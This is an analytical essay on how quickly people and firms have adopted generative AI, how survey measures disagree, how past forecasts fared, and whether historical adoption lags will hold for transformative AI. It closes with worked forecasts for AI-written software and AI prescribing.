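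Microsoft uses data from its own products to estimate the share of working-age people worldwide who use AI. The share was 18.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告* (2026). That is about a billion people, which is consistent with OpenAI's total. The share ranged from 70.1 percent in the United Arab Emirates to an average of 16.2 percent in poorer countries. Adoption was probably still below 10 percent in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

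Microsoft's figure for the United States, 33 percent, is far below what Americans report in surveys. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that 62 percent of adults aged 18 to 64 used generative AI in May 2026, up from 45 percent in August 2024. The Pew Research Center found that 49 percent of all adults used chatbots, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT leads as 49% of Americans adopt AI, changing search habits*. Pew's sample included people over 64, who probably use AI less.

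### Compared with computers and the internet

Esposito and Zhang compare technologies at the same age, counting from what they consider the first usable product.

| Technology | Starting point | Share of US workers using it at work |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | First mass-market models, 1977 | 25% after 7 years, 46% after 16 |
| Internet | Opening to commerce, 1995 | 26% after 5 years, 42% after 6 |
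| Generative AI | GPT-2, 2019 | 33% after 5 years, 45% after 7 |

On this count, AI has spread at about the same speed as the internet and more than twice as fast as the computer. But hardly anyone used GPT-2, an early text generator, at work. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI reached 45 percent of workers in three and a half years. Computers took 12 years to reach that share, counting from the nearest equivalent, the release of the IBM PC in 1981.

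Most office workers already owned everything they needed to try AI, an advantage that computers lacked. In the table, someone who asks a chatbot one question a month also counts the same as someone who uses it all day.

### How many firms use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In September 2023, 3.7 percent said they had used it to produce goods or services, and by October 2025 the share was 10 percent. The next month, the bureau changed the question to cover "any of its business functions", and the share rose to 17 percent. It reached 24 percent by October 2026. That figure is comparable with the 17 percent but not with the earlier 10 percent, which would make adoption appear to have more than doubled in a year.

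Even the new question may miss a lot of AI use. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that five times as many European firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production. Applying that ratio to the old US figures for early 2025 would put the share of US firms using AI at about 34 percent. The European survey lists eight kinds of AI, which may remind firms of uses they would otherwise forget.

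Estimates of AI use also depend on which firms are sampled. In 2025 Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* used corporate card payments to estimate that nearly 40 percent of American businesses were paying for AI, about four times the Census figure. The data came from Ramp, a card company whose customers may adopt new technology unusually early.

AI use also varies by industry. In May 2026 it was 39.7 percent in the information sector, 33.9 percent in finance and about 14 percent in retail, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 57 percent of firms that used AI did so in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing.

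In *How Organizations Use AI*, Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied records from ChatGPT Enterprise, the version OpenAI sells to large organizations. Among US public companies, the median customer had 2,934 employees, compared with 424 for the median non-customer. Customers had spent more per employee on research, sales and administration in earlier years, which fits the idea that a firm needs complements before AI is useful. Within firms, early-career workers sent eight or nine more messages a week than the average user.

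These records don't rely on people remembering how often they use AI, but they cover only one product, so a company that used a rival's chatbot could count as a non-customer. All five researchers worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors.

### Why the surveys disagree

Two Census surveys from early 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, 55 percent of workers said they had used AI on the job. In the other, only 18 percent of firms said they used it. Most of the gap comes from what each survey counted:

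| What the survey counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Workers who have ever used AI for any of 11 job tasks | 55% |
| Workers who used it in the past week | 39% |
| Workers who used it every day in the past week | 13% |
| Firms using AI in a business function | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Firms whose workers use AI for tasks, weighted by number of employees | 41% |

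The worker figures come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). It found that 55 percent of workers had used AI. Of these users, 30 percent hadn't used it in the past week, so 39 percent of all workers had. Only 24 percent of users, or 13 percent of all workers, had used it every day. Other surveys that asked similar questions got similar results. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports 39.2 percent for use in the past week, and Gallup found 13 percent for daily use, according to The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026).

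Large firms use AI more, so the 18 percent of firms that use it employ 32 percent of workers. Including firms that have no official use of AI but know that their staff use it brings the total to 41 percent.

That would account for the 39 percent of workers who used AI in the past week only if about 95 percent of the staff at those firms had used it. Even among computer research scientists, the occupation where AI is most common, only 87 percent use it at all. Many people must therefore use AI at work without their employer reporting it. Others work for the government or themselves, so the business survey doesn't cover them.

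Gallup's headline figure of 50 percent counted workers who used AI at least a few times a year. A forecast that half of American workers would use AI by 2026 was therefore right if it included occasional use, but far too high if it meant daily use. Surveys can also disagree about whether use is rising or falling. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that one recent survey found falling use at work while two others found it rising.

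### How much work AI does

Use is much smaller when measured in hours. In the second quarter of 2026, American workers used generative AI for 6.3 percent of their working hours and said it saved them 2.2 percent of their working hours. In a 40-hour week, that averages two and a half hours of use and 52 minutes saved. For the 39 percent who had used AI that week, the averages are about six and a half hours of use and a little over two hours saved. These are workers' own estimates, and people may find it hard to judge how long a job would have taken without AI.

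Most of the growth has come from new users. Bick and colleagues found that the time each user spent with AI at work had stayed about the same since late 2024.

ChatGPT Enterprise seems to show much faster growth. Its output, measured in tokens (short pieces of text), rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It rose fourfold among organizations that had already joined by June 2025, so about half the growth came from existing customers. But *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) reports that the share of hours all American workers said AI saved them rose only from 1.8 to 2.2 percent over roughly the same period. The two measures cover different groups, and a model can write longer answers without saving anyone more time.

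There is less evidence on agents, AI systems that carry out a series of steps on their own. Up to March 2026, nearly all ChatGPT Enterprise output came from chat and other tools that weren't agents. In October, Microsoft said that companies were using agents in core operations and that daily users of its Copilot assistant had grown more than fivefold, according to PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows* (2026). Microsoft sells these products, and a Copilot user may never use an agent. The hours survey could also miss much of what agents do, because an agent can work for hours while its user does something else.

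### Software developers and medical secretaries

Bick and colleagues describe AI adoption as "widespread but shallow". In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI. But the share of workers using AI for a given task exceeds half in fewer than 3 percent of tasks, and never exceeds 70 percent.

Software development is among the fields that use AI most heavily. Between August 2025 and May 2026, 78.8 percent of software developers used AI in their jobs. The tasks with the highest rates of AI use included designing computer systems (59.5 percent) and building websites (54.6 percent). Developers work on screens and can often check AI's code immediately by running it.

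Medical secretaries also spend much of their day handling text on a computer, so they are a better comparison than nurses, who do a lot of physical work. One widely used measure of what AI can do predicted that 61 percent of medical secretaries would use it, but only 16.8 percent did, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of the same research. Medical secretaries handle confidential records, and a mistake could harm a patient. AI in radiology faced similar obstacles.

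Differences between jobs explain only part of the variation in AI use. In most occupations, some people use AI while colleagues doing the same work don't. People who had used AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks, which suggests that workers will use it more widely as they gain experience. It could also mean that the keenest users started first.

### Effects on productivity

The hours survey gives a rough upper limit on how much generative AI has raised productivity by saving workers time. The share of working hours saved rose by about 0.4 percentage points in the year to the second quarter of 2026. If workers had used all that extra time to produce equally valuable output, annual productivity growth would have been about 0.4 points higher. The true effect of the time savings was probably smaller, because some people finish early or spend the time checking for AI's mistakes.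 The estimate leaves out improvements in the quality of work and any work agents do without workers noticing.

Capital spending at five technology companies rose to $412 billion in 2025 amid an infrastructure boom, or about 1.31 percent of US GDP, according to TechInformed. This figure measures investment rather than the gains from using AI, since building a data centre adds to GDP even if nobody uses it. The Federal Reserve note that gave the figure contains no claim that AI had yet paid off across the economy.

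TechInformed also describes a March working paper from the Atlanta Fed that did find productivity gains. According to the paper, the gains varied by sector and were expected to strengthen in 2026, especially in finance and high-skill services. Larger gains may come later, as they did with computers, although Lichtenberg reports that firms seem slower to invest in reorganizing work than they were in the 1990s.

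### Effects on jobs and hiring

Studies of employment, several of which Esposito and Zhang summarize, have reached different conclusions partly because they looked at different people. Danish records showed no effect on workers' earnings or hours two years after they adopted AI, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out changes of more than 2 percent. In the United States, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent relative to less exposed ones.

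Both findings could be right. If firms keep their current staff but hire fewer beginners, existing workers' pay and hours won't change. Comparing occupations rules out causes that affect all young workers equally, but not causes specific to the exposed jobs, such as technology companies hiring too many people during the pandemic.

Esposito and Zhang found no clear effect of AI on jobs across whole industries. From late 2022 to early 2026, existing workplaces lost slightly more jobs in industries more exposed to AI. The difference was 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.9, so the true figure could plausibly range from about 3 points fewer losses to 5 points more. They point out that AI could be having no effect, or one spreading too slowly to appear in these figures yet. Two other studies they cite found 10 to 20 percent more new firms in industries where AI was most useful to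 founders, but new firms take time to hire.

Esposito and Zhang also cite Revelio Labs, which tracks jobs using data from workers' profiles. By August 2026, job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI were 29 percent below those in the least exposed. But firms that had adopted AI were adding staff faster than firms that hadn't. Neither comparison can show that AI was the cause, and firms that are already growing may be more likely to adopt AI. Postings are also an imperfect guide to hiring, because companies fill some jobs through referrals and internal moves.

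In a Census Bureau survey, only 2 percent of firms said AI had led them to reduce employment, though firms may not count jobs they decided not to advertise.

### Forecasts that have come due

OpenAI aimed to have a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026). It announced that it had passed a billion at the end of July 2026 (*OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). The company's target may have been deliberately ambitious.

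Extrapolating from earlier technologies would have greatly underestimated how fast ChatGPT spread in the United States. Adoption times for household technologies had been getting shorter, and Epoch AI extended that trend to 2022. The trend implied that ChatGPT would take about 8 years to reach 10 percent of Americans and 10.5 years to reach 30 percent. Epoch estimates that it took just under 2 years to reach 10 percent and about 2.5 years to reach 30 percent.

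| Forecast | Made | Due | Happened | Signed error | Delay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT has 1 billion weekly users (OpenAI) | End of 2024 (assumed) | End of 2025 | July 2026 | +7 months | 1.6 |
| 10% of Americans use ChatGPT weekly (Epoch's trend) | 2022 (reconstructed) | 2030 | 2024 | −6 years | 0.25 |
| 30% of Americans use ChatGPT weekly (Epoch's trend) | 2022 (reconstructed) | 2033 | 2025 | −8 years | 0.24 |
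| 22% of US firms use AI (firms' own plans) | Winter 2025–26 | Mid-2026 | July 2026 | About 0 | About 1 |

Epoch's calculation is a backtest, not a forecast published in 2022, and it compares individual users with households. Neither problem could explain errors of six to eight years. The older technologies were mostly appliances and services that a household had to buy or have installed, while anyone with a phone could use ChatGPT for free.

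EMARKETER's forecast may also be too slow. The company expected more than half of US internet users to use generative AI by 2027, and almost 60 percent by 2030. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 62 percent of working-age adults already used it in May 2026. EMARKETER may have used a stricter definition of use or counted more age groups.

The most accurate forecasts came from the firms themselves. The Census survey includes a question about whether businesses expect to be using AI in six months, and the answers in the winter of 2025–26 implied a share of 22 percent. The share in July was 21.7 percent, according to Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *TIME's 2026 Best Colleges Ranking*. Assuming no change from January would have given 17.7 percent. TechInformed reports that firms' forecasts were at first too high, then too low, and came close only by late 2025. Firms were also predicting their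 own decisions a few months ahead, which is much easier than predicting what millions of strangers will do in ten years.

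## Whether past delays apply to transformative AI

Forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, range from next year to the next century. Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve and how long people and organizations will take to adopt it. The record of earlier technologies is mainly evidence about adoption, so it applies more to forecasts of when AI will be widely used than to forecasts of when it will be capable enough.

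### What the main forecasts date

The best-known forecast of rapid change is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading AI company in early 2027, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) follows by the end of the year. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that these dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing, so they were one author's central estimate and not the group's.

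*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario predicted. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, later raised the figure to about 75 percent. If progress continued at 75 percent of the predicted pace, the delay ratio would be 1.33, which just fails Mullins's 30 percent test.

They have also kept revising their forecasts. One milestone they track is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo's median for it moved about two years closer in 2026:

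| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Around the start of 2026 | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 |

The first two dates come from *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026). The third comes from *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), in which Halstead's median was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. Lifland gave a 10 percent chance that the milestone would come after October 2070.

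The August update includes a simple calculation that shows where such dates come from. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at AI companies twice as fast, a gain of 1 over working without it. He assumed that this gain doubles every five months and that a speed-up of 20 times, a gain of 19, would be enough for an Automated Coder:

$$5 \times \log_2\frac{20-1}{2-1} \approx 21 \text{ months}$$

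That gives May 2028, but the result depends heavily on the starting figure, which is hard to measure. Kokotajlo treats a speed-up of 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, and starting from there moves the date to about spring 2030.

In November the group revised its forecasts again, after the evaluation organization METR estimated that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Ten months earlier, Lifland's median for such AI was 2035. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development, and both are about what AI could do, so companies could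 still take years to replace workers with it.

Leaders of AI companies have forecast both when advanced AI will arrive and how long its effects will take. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that some expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can, within one to four years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and could then compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10.

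In January 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". This hedged, one-year adoption forecast probably failed, because ChatGPT's business customers were still making little use of agents in early 2026.

AI researchers as a group have expected much later dates. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues summarize, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Respondents were told to "think feasibility, not adoption" for both milestones, so the 69-year gap is not an estimate of the adoption lag, although Sarma and colleagues say that the second milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. A machine that could do every task could presumably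 do every job, so the gap suggests that the researchers' answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. The survey also predates most of the systems people now use.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the main opposing view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. By "normal" they mean that AI will spread as other powerful technologies have, even if its capabilities improve quickly.

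Narayanan and Kapoor restated this position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026). The three expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but say that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects. They also plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, a possibility that Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay barely discussed.

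| Forecast | Date | What it dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI can automate all white-collar work (Lifland and colleagues, November 2026) | 35–65% chance before 2028 | Capability |
| Agents change companies' output (Altman, 2025) | 2025 | Deployment |
| Machines outperform humans at every task (survey, 2023) | 2047 | Capability |
| Machines could do every job (survey, 2023) | 2116 | Capability |
| AI transforms the economy (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) | Decades away | Deployment and its effects |

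Some of these forecasts are compatible. AI might be able to do all white-collar work by 2028 and still take until the 2040s to transform the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast is hard to grade because it has no year. When supporters of *AI 2027* asked them to describe the world in 2035 or 2045, they declined, saying that such scenarios make sense only within the other side's worldview.

### Claims that transformation is inevitable

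Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that disagreements about transformative AI are more about how history works than about the technology. They divide believers into "strong transformationalists", who think radical change is certain, and "weak" ones, who think it is likely. Kokotajlo and Lifland publish probabilities, which puts them closer to the weak group.

Confident predictions of such a transformation date back more than a century. The historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and concluded that human thought was accelerating in the same way. In 1909 he predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. It is hard to say what would have counted as fulfilling that prediction. His horizon was also so long that the prediction could come true as late as 2060 and still pass Mullins's 30 percent test.

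The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Fisher and Severini call the most influential of the strong group, accepts that the growth of each technology levels off in an S-shaped curve. But he argues that each new technology builds on the last, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. He expects human and machine intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s. Even if Kurzweil is right about the overall pattern, it can't be used to predict when people will adopt any one technology. For example, computing power grew enormously between 1995 and 1998, but people in Swindon still preferred cash to Mondex cards.

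Believing that a technology is inevitable can also speed up its development. Fisher and Severini point out that people who expect AGI have a strong reason to build it first. But investment can produce a technology without making customers want it, as bankers who expected a cashless society discovered. Competition between AI companies is therefore a better reason to expect capable AI early than to expect people to adopt it early.

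Kokotajlo's own record shows a similar split. In 2021 he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that it now reads like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that its technical predictions were "eerily accurate", but that its predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction and that Kokotajlo conceded this. The scenario gave a large role to AI-driven propaganda and censorship, which Kokotajlo expected to split the internet into rival ideological territories.

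The split wasn't complete, because Kokotajlo also correctly predicted that governments would broadly restrict exports of AI chips. A single scenario is weak evidence, but both sides of the debate agree on what this one got right. Its record is a reason to take his capability dates seriously but give less weight to his forecasts of how society will respond.

### The argument from history

The case for expecting a long delay starts from the premise that AI changes the economy only when people use it for valuable work. Putting electricity and computers to such use took decades, because firms had to reorganize and wait for complementary inputs. Firms that adopt AI face many of the same obstacles, so its largest effects should also come long after the technology works.

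Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages: developers build a model, they turn it into a product, users learn what it is good for, and organizations and laws change so that it can be fully used. Each stage has its own speed limit, and better models mainly speed up the early ones.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that the limits on AI adoption are strictest where mistakes are dangerous. Its example is a program that the health-software company Epic built to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and by then a warning was of little use.

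Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. They were puzzled when people disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 began to agree with them, since their argument would be the same if the model had been brilliant. New capabilities, however impressive, therefore can't refute it. Evidence that many firms had quickly reorganized around AI would count against it, but so far there is little.

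The weakest step in the argument is the claim that AI resembles electricity and computers closely enough for their delays to apply to it. Electricity and computers are famous for spreading slowly, but mobile phones and solar panels spread faster than forecasters expected. Past adoption is therefore consistent with a short lag as well as a long one. People who expect a short lag for AI usually give one of four reasons.

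### AI on devices people already have

Factories had to buy motors before they could use electricity, but people can use AI on phones they already own, and an improved model can reach hundreds of millions of them within a day.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in AI as Normal Technology that "deployment is not diffusion", because diffusion depends on how many people use a capability, how often and what for. In an American Medical Association survey, most doctors used AI, but many of the uses were routine, such as transcribing notes. About 12 percent of doctors used it to help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent the year before.

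Later data have weakened some of their other evidence. They noted that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but took about another year to reach 200 million, and concluded that growth had slowed sharply once curious people had tried it. The total has since grown sixfold. They also pointed out that almost a year after OpenAI released slower "thinking" models, which reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of users chose them on a given day. GPT-5 then began choosing the thinking mode automatically, and Altman reported within days that daily use among free users had risen to 7 percent. Better product design quickly increased use that had seemed to be limited by how slowly people change their habits.

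Even so, existing devices remove only the wait for equipment. In the Goldman Sachs figures for computers, hardware was at most 37 percent of the cost. A firm that already owns every device it needs for AI still has to pay for the rest, such as software and reorganization. Existing devices explain why a billion people use AI, but they don't show that firms will reorganize any faster than they did for computers.

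### AI that does its own integration

Unlike an electric motor, which couldn't redesign a factory, an AI system might be able to redesign an office by reading the firm's records, connecting its old software and writing new procedures. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI would become a "drop-in remote worker", which a company could start using as easily as it hires a new remote employee.

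The historical record can't rule this out, because no earlier technology could do office work by itself. How much it would help depends on how much of the delay consists of work that AI can do. Suppose adoption would normally take L years, AI can do a share f of the work that fills those years, and it does that share s times faster:

$$\text{new lag} = L\left(1 - f + \frac{f}{s}\right)$$

For a lag of 12 years, roughly the time that computers took to have their greatest effect on productivity, the results are:

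| Share of the delay that AI can work on | Lag if AI works 10 times faster | Lag if AI works instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8.8 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 6.6 years | 6 years |
| 80% | 3.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 90% | 2.3 years | 1.2 years |

Beyond a certain point, making AI faster saves little additional time. If AI can do only 30 percent of the work, going from ten times faster to instant saves less than half a year. People who expect transformation within a few years of AI becoming capable enough in effect assume that it can do close to 90 percent of the work, while Narayanan and Kapoor assume a much lower share.

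The share probably varies a lot between industries. Better software engineers, human or AI, might have rescued the Australian Securities Exchange's settlement system, because the main problem was the software. But AI can't give itself permission to drive on California's freeways or change how insurers pay hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor cite air traffic control, which still relies on technology from the middle of the last century although everyone can see the drawbacks. Scientists also use AI heavily, but Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that it helps them less with laboratory experiments. AI can't shorten an experiment that has to run for six months.

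New firms could avoid some of the delay. A company that starts with AI agents has no old procedures to replace, and if it charges less, its rivals must change or lose customers. Something similar happened in the 1920s, when manufacturers built new factories around electric motors. But a new hospital needs the same licences as an old one, so new firms can avoid delay most easily in lightly regulated work such as software and marketing.

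Integration by AI is therefore a good reason to expect shorter lags than in the past, especially for office work, but not a reason to assume the lag will disappear.

### AI that speeds up AI research

An AI company can use its own models to build better ones. It can do this without waiting for customers to adopt the models or regulators to approve them, and its staff already know how to use the technology. If AI speeds up research enough, each generation could help build the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement. None of the delayed technologies discussed so far improved itself this way.

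METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside evidence. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

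Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. The estimate also covers well-specified tasks, which AI handles best. It falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers, which could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

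Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Taking 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale gives almost the same number:

$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$$

With METR's low figure of 1.3, the same calculation gives only 1.2. The group based its November forecasts more on METR's estimate than on any other evidence, so it would probably move them later again if the true figure were near the bottom of METR's range.

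Google's evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development is mixed. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's AI progress. AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Google credited the new model's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment. But on 29 November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

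The two statements may be compatible. If each advance takes twice as much work as the last, and AI lets researchers do twice as much work, progress stays on its old trend even though AI is a major factor in it. Kavukcuoglu also seems to have used the term loosely, for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The October report deserves more weight on whether progress had sped up, because it relied on measurements and an executive in an interview has a product to promote. Neither statement shows that Google was close to doing research without people.

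Tests of whole research projects also suggest that people are still necessary. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The best attempts used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time and achieved 15 percent of the human technique's gain. The test covered only one technique, and the agents could still be very useful to a human who chose the idea. In a separate test by Kapoor and colleagues, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents produced. The team sees a "growing chasm" between AI's results on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones.

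If AI speeds up AI research, capabilities will arrive sooner, but that alone won't shorten the adoption lag. Suppose a capability is 6 years away and adoption will take another 12. Doubling the pace of research cuts the total wait from 18 years to 15. The wait would shrink far more if the resulting systems could also do most of the integration. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that improving a system's design can't remove obstacles outside it, but they concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

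### Harms that need few users

A technology doesn't have to spread widely to do damage. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that disrupted thousands of computers on the internet. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations, and that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, but the hackers didn't need AI to be widely adopted to carry them out.

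Narayanan and Kapoor say that risks, like benefits, arise when people deploy AI, which gives society time to prepare. This is reasonable for a risk such as bad medical advice, which grows with the number of patients, but much less reassuring for cyberattacks, because one group can deploy a tool in an afternoon. Lifland and colleagues also worry that systems a company uses only internally could cause harm before the company sells them to anyone.

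Slow adoption can make an attack worse, because defences have to spread too. Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack used that flaw to infect more than 200,000 computers without the fix, many of them in British hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize the general problem and recommend investing in resilience, a society's ability to absorb and recover from harm.

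The history of slow adoption therefore offers almost no reassurance about harms of this kind. But these harms are separate from economic transformation. A wave of cyberattacks could be a disaster in 2027 even if AI has not changed how most people work by then.

### Two worked forecasts

The same steps can turn a capability date into a rough adoption forecast. The forecaster defines the event, estimates when the technology will work, checks which obstacles are present and adds a range of lags. The two examples below assume particular capability dates, lags and shares of the delay that AI could work on, and other people could reasonably choose different values.

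#### AI agents do most of a firm's software work

The event occurs when more than half of the code changes at a typical large firm need no human to steer or contribute to them. At Google, one of the leading AI developers, about 12 percent of code changes met that description in October 2026.

The three capability dates considered here are 2027, 2029 and 2033. The 2027 date follows Lifland and colleagues' November forecast, and 2029 is Halstead's August median. The 2033 date assumes that the wait will be three times as long as Halstead expected.

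AI faces few of the obstacles in software development that held back other technologies. Most firms need no licence to use an AI agent, they can test code before using it, and nearly four-fifths of developers already use AI. But firms have to change how they work, because they must decide who checks the code and who is responsible when it fails. Old systems that nobody fully understands will also slow adoption, especially in banks.

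The early, middle and late estimates of the lag are 1, 5 and 12 years. The last two are a little shorter than Mansfield's average and longest times for large firms, because there are fewer obstacles.

Adding the two gives 2028, 2034 or 2045. If AI can do 80 percent of the integration work ten times faster, the lags shrink to about 0.3, 1.4 and 3.4 years, and the dates become 2027, 2030 and 2036.

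#### AI prescribes without a doctor

The event is AI issuing a tenth of new prescriptions in the United States without a clinician approving each one. A small version began on 5 October 2026, when Utah started a pilot that lets an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, October 2026). The system chooses from a short list of topical treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs.

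The capability date of 2027, 2029 or 2034 is for handling a wide range of common conditions, which is much harder than handling acne. Even for acne, the pilot can't establish safety quickly. If none of the first 500 patients is seriously harmed, the calculation used earlier for road deaths shows with 95 percent confidence only that the risk is below about 1 in 170. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 patients without serious harm. The pilot is reasonable mainly because acne creams are unlikely to cause serious harm.

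Licensing, liability and rare failures are serious obstacles, as they were in radiology. Doctors also already provide a service that works, at least for patients who can get an appointment. Pharmacies would have to accept an AI's prescriptions, and insurers would have to pay for them.

**Lag of 4, 12 or 30 years**

In breast screening, software was first cleared to report some mammograms alone three years after it matched radiologists, and this use is not yet widespread. Nurse practitioners are a closer legal comparison. American states began letting them prescribe in the 1970s, and Georgia became the last to do so in 2006.

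The resulting dates are 2031, 2041 or 2064. AI could help by analysing safety data and preparing applications, but legislatures, courts and insurers would still determine much of the timing. If AI can do 30 percent of the work ten times faster, the dates become 2030, 2038 and 2056.

#### How the two results compare

| Forecast | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software work, ordinary lag | 2028 | 2034 | 2045 |
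| Software work, AI shortens the lag | 2027 | 2030 | 2036 |
| Prescribing, ordinary lag | 2031 | 2041 | 2064 |
| Prescribing, AI shortens the lag | 2030 | 2038 | 2056 |

The early and late dates each combine two extreme assumptions, so they are less likely than either assumption alone. The ranges also leave out the possibility that the event never happens. For example, voters might decide that a person must always approve a prescription, which would keep adoption low.

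Once AI shortens the lag, the software forecast depends mostly on when agents become good enough. If that happens in 2027 instead of 2029, the middle date moves from 2030 to 2028. The same two-year improvement moves the middle date for prescribing from 2038 to 2036. Changing the law would move it more. If most states allowed AI prescribing quickly enough to cut the lag to four years, the middle date would be 2033, even if the technology still arrived in 2029.
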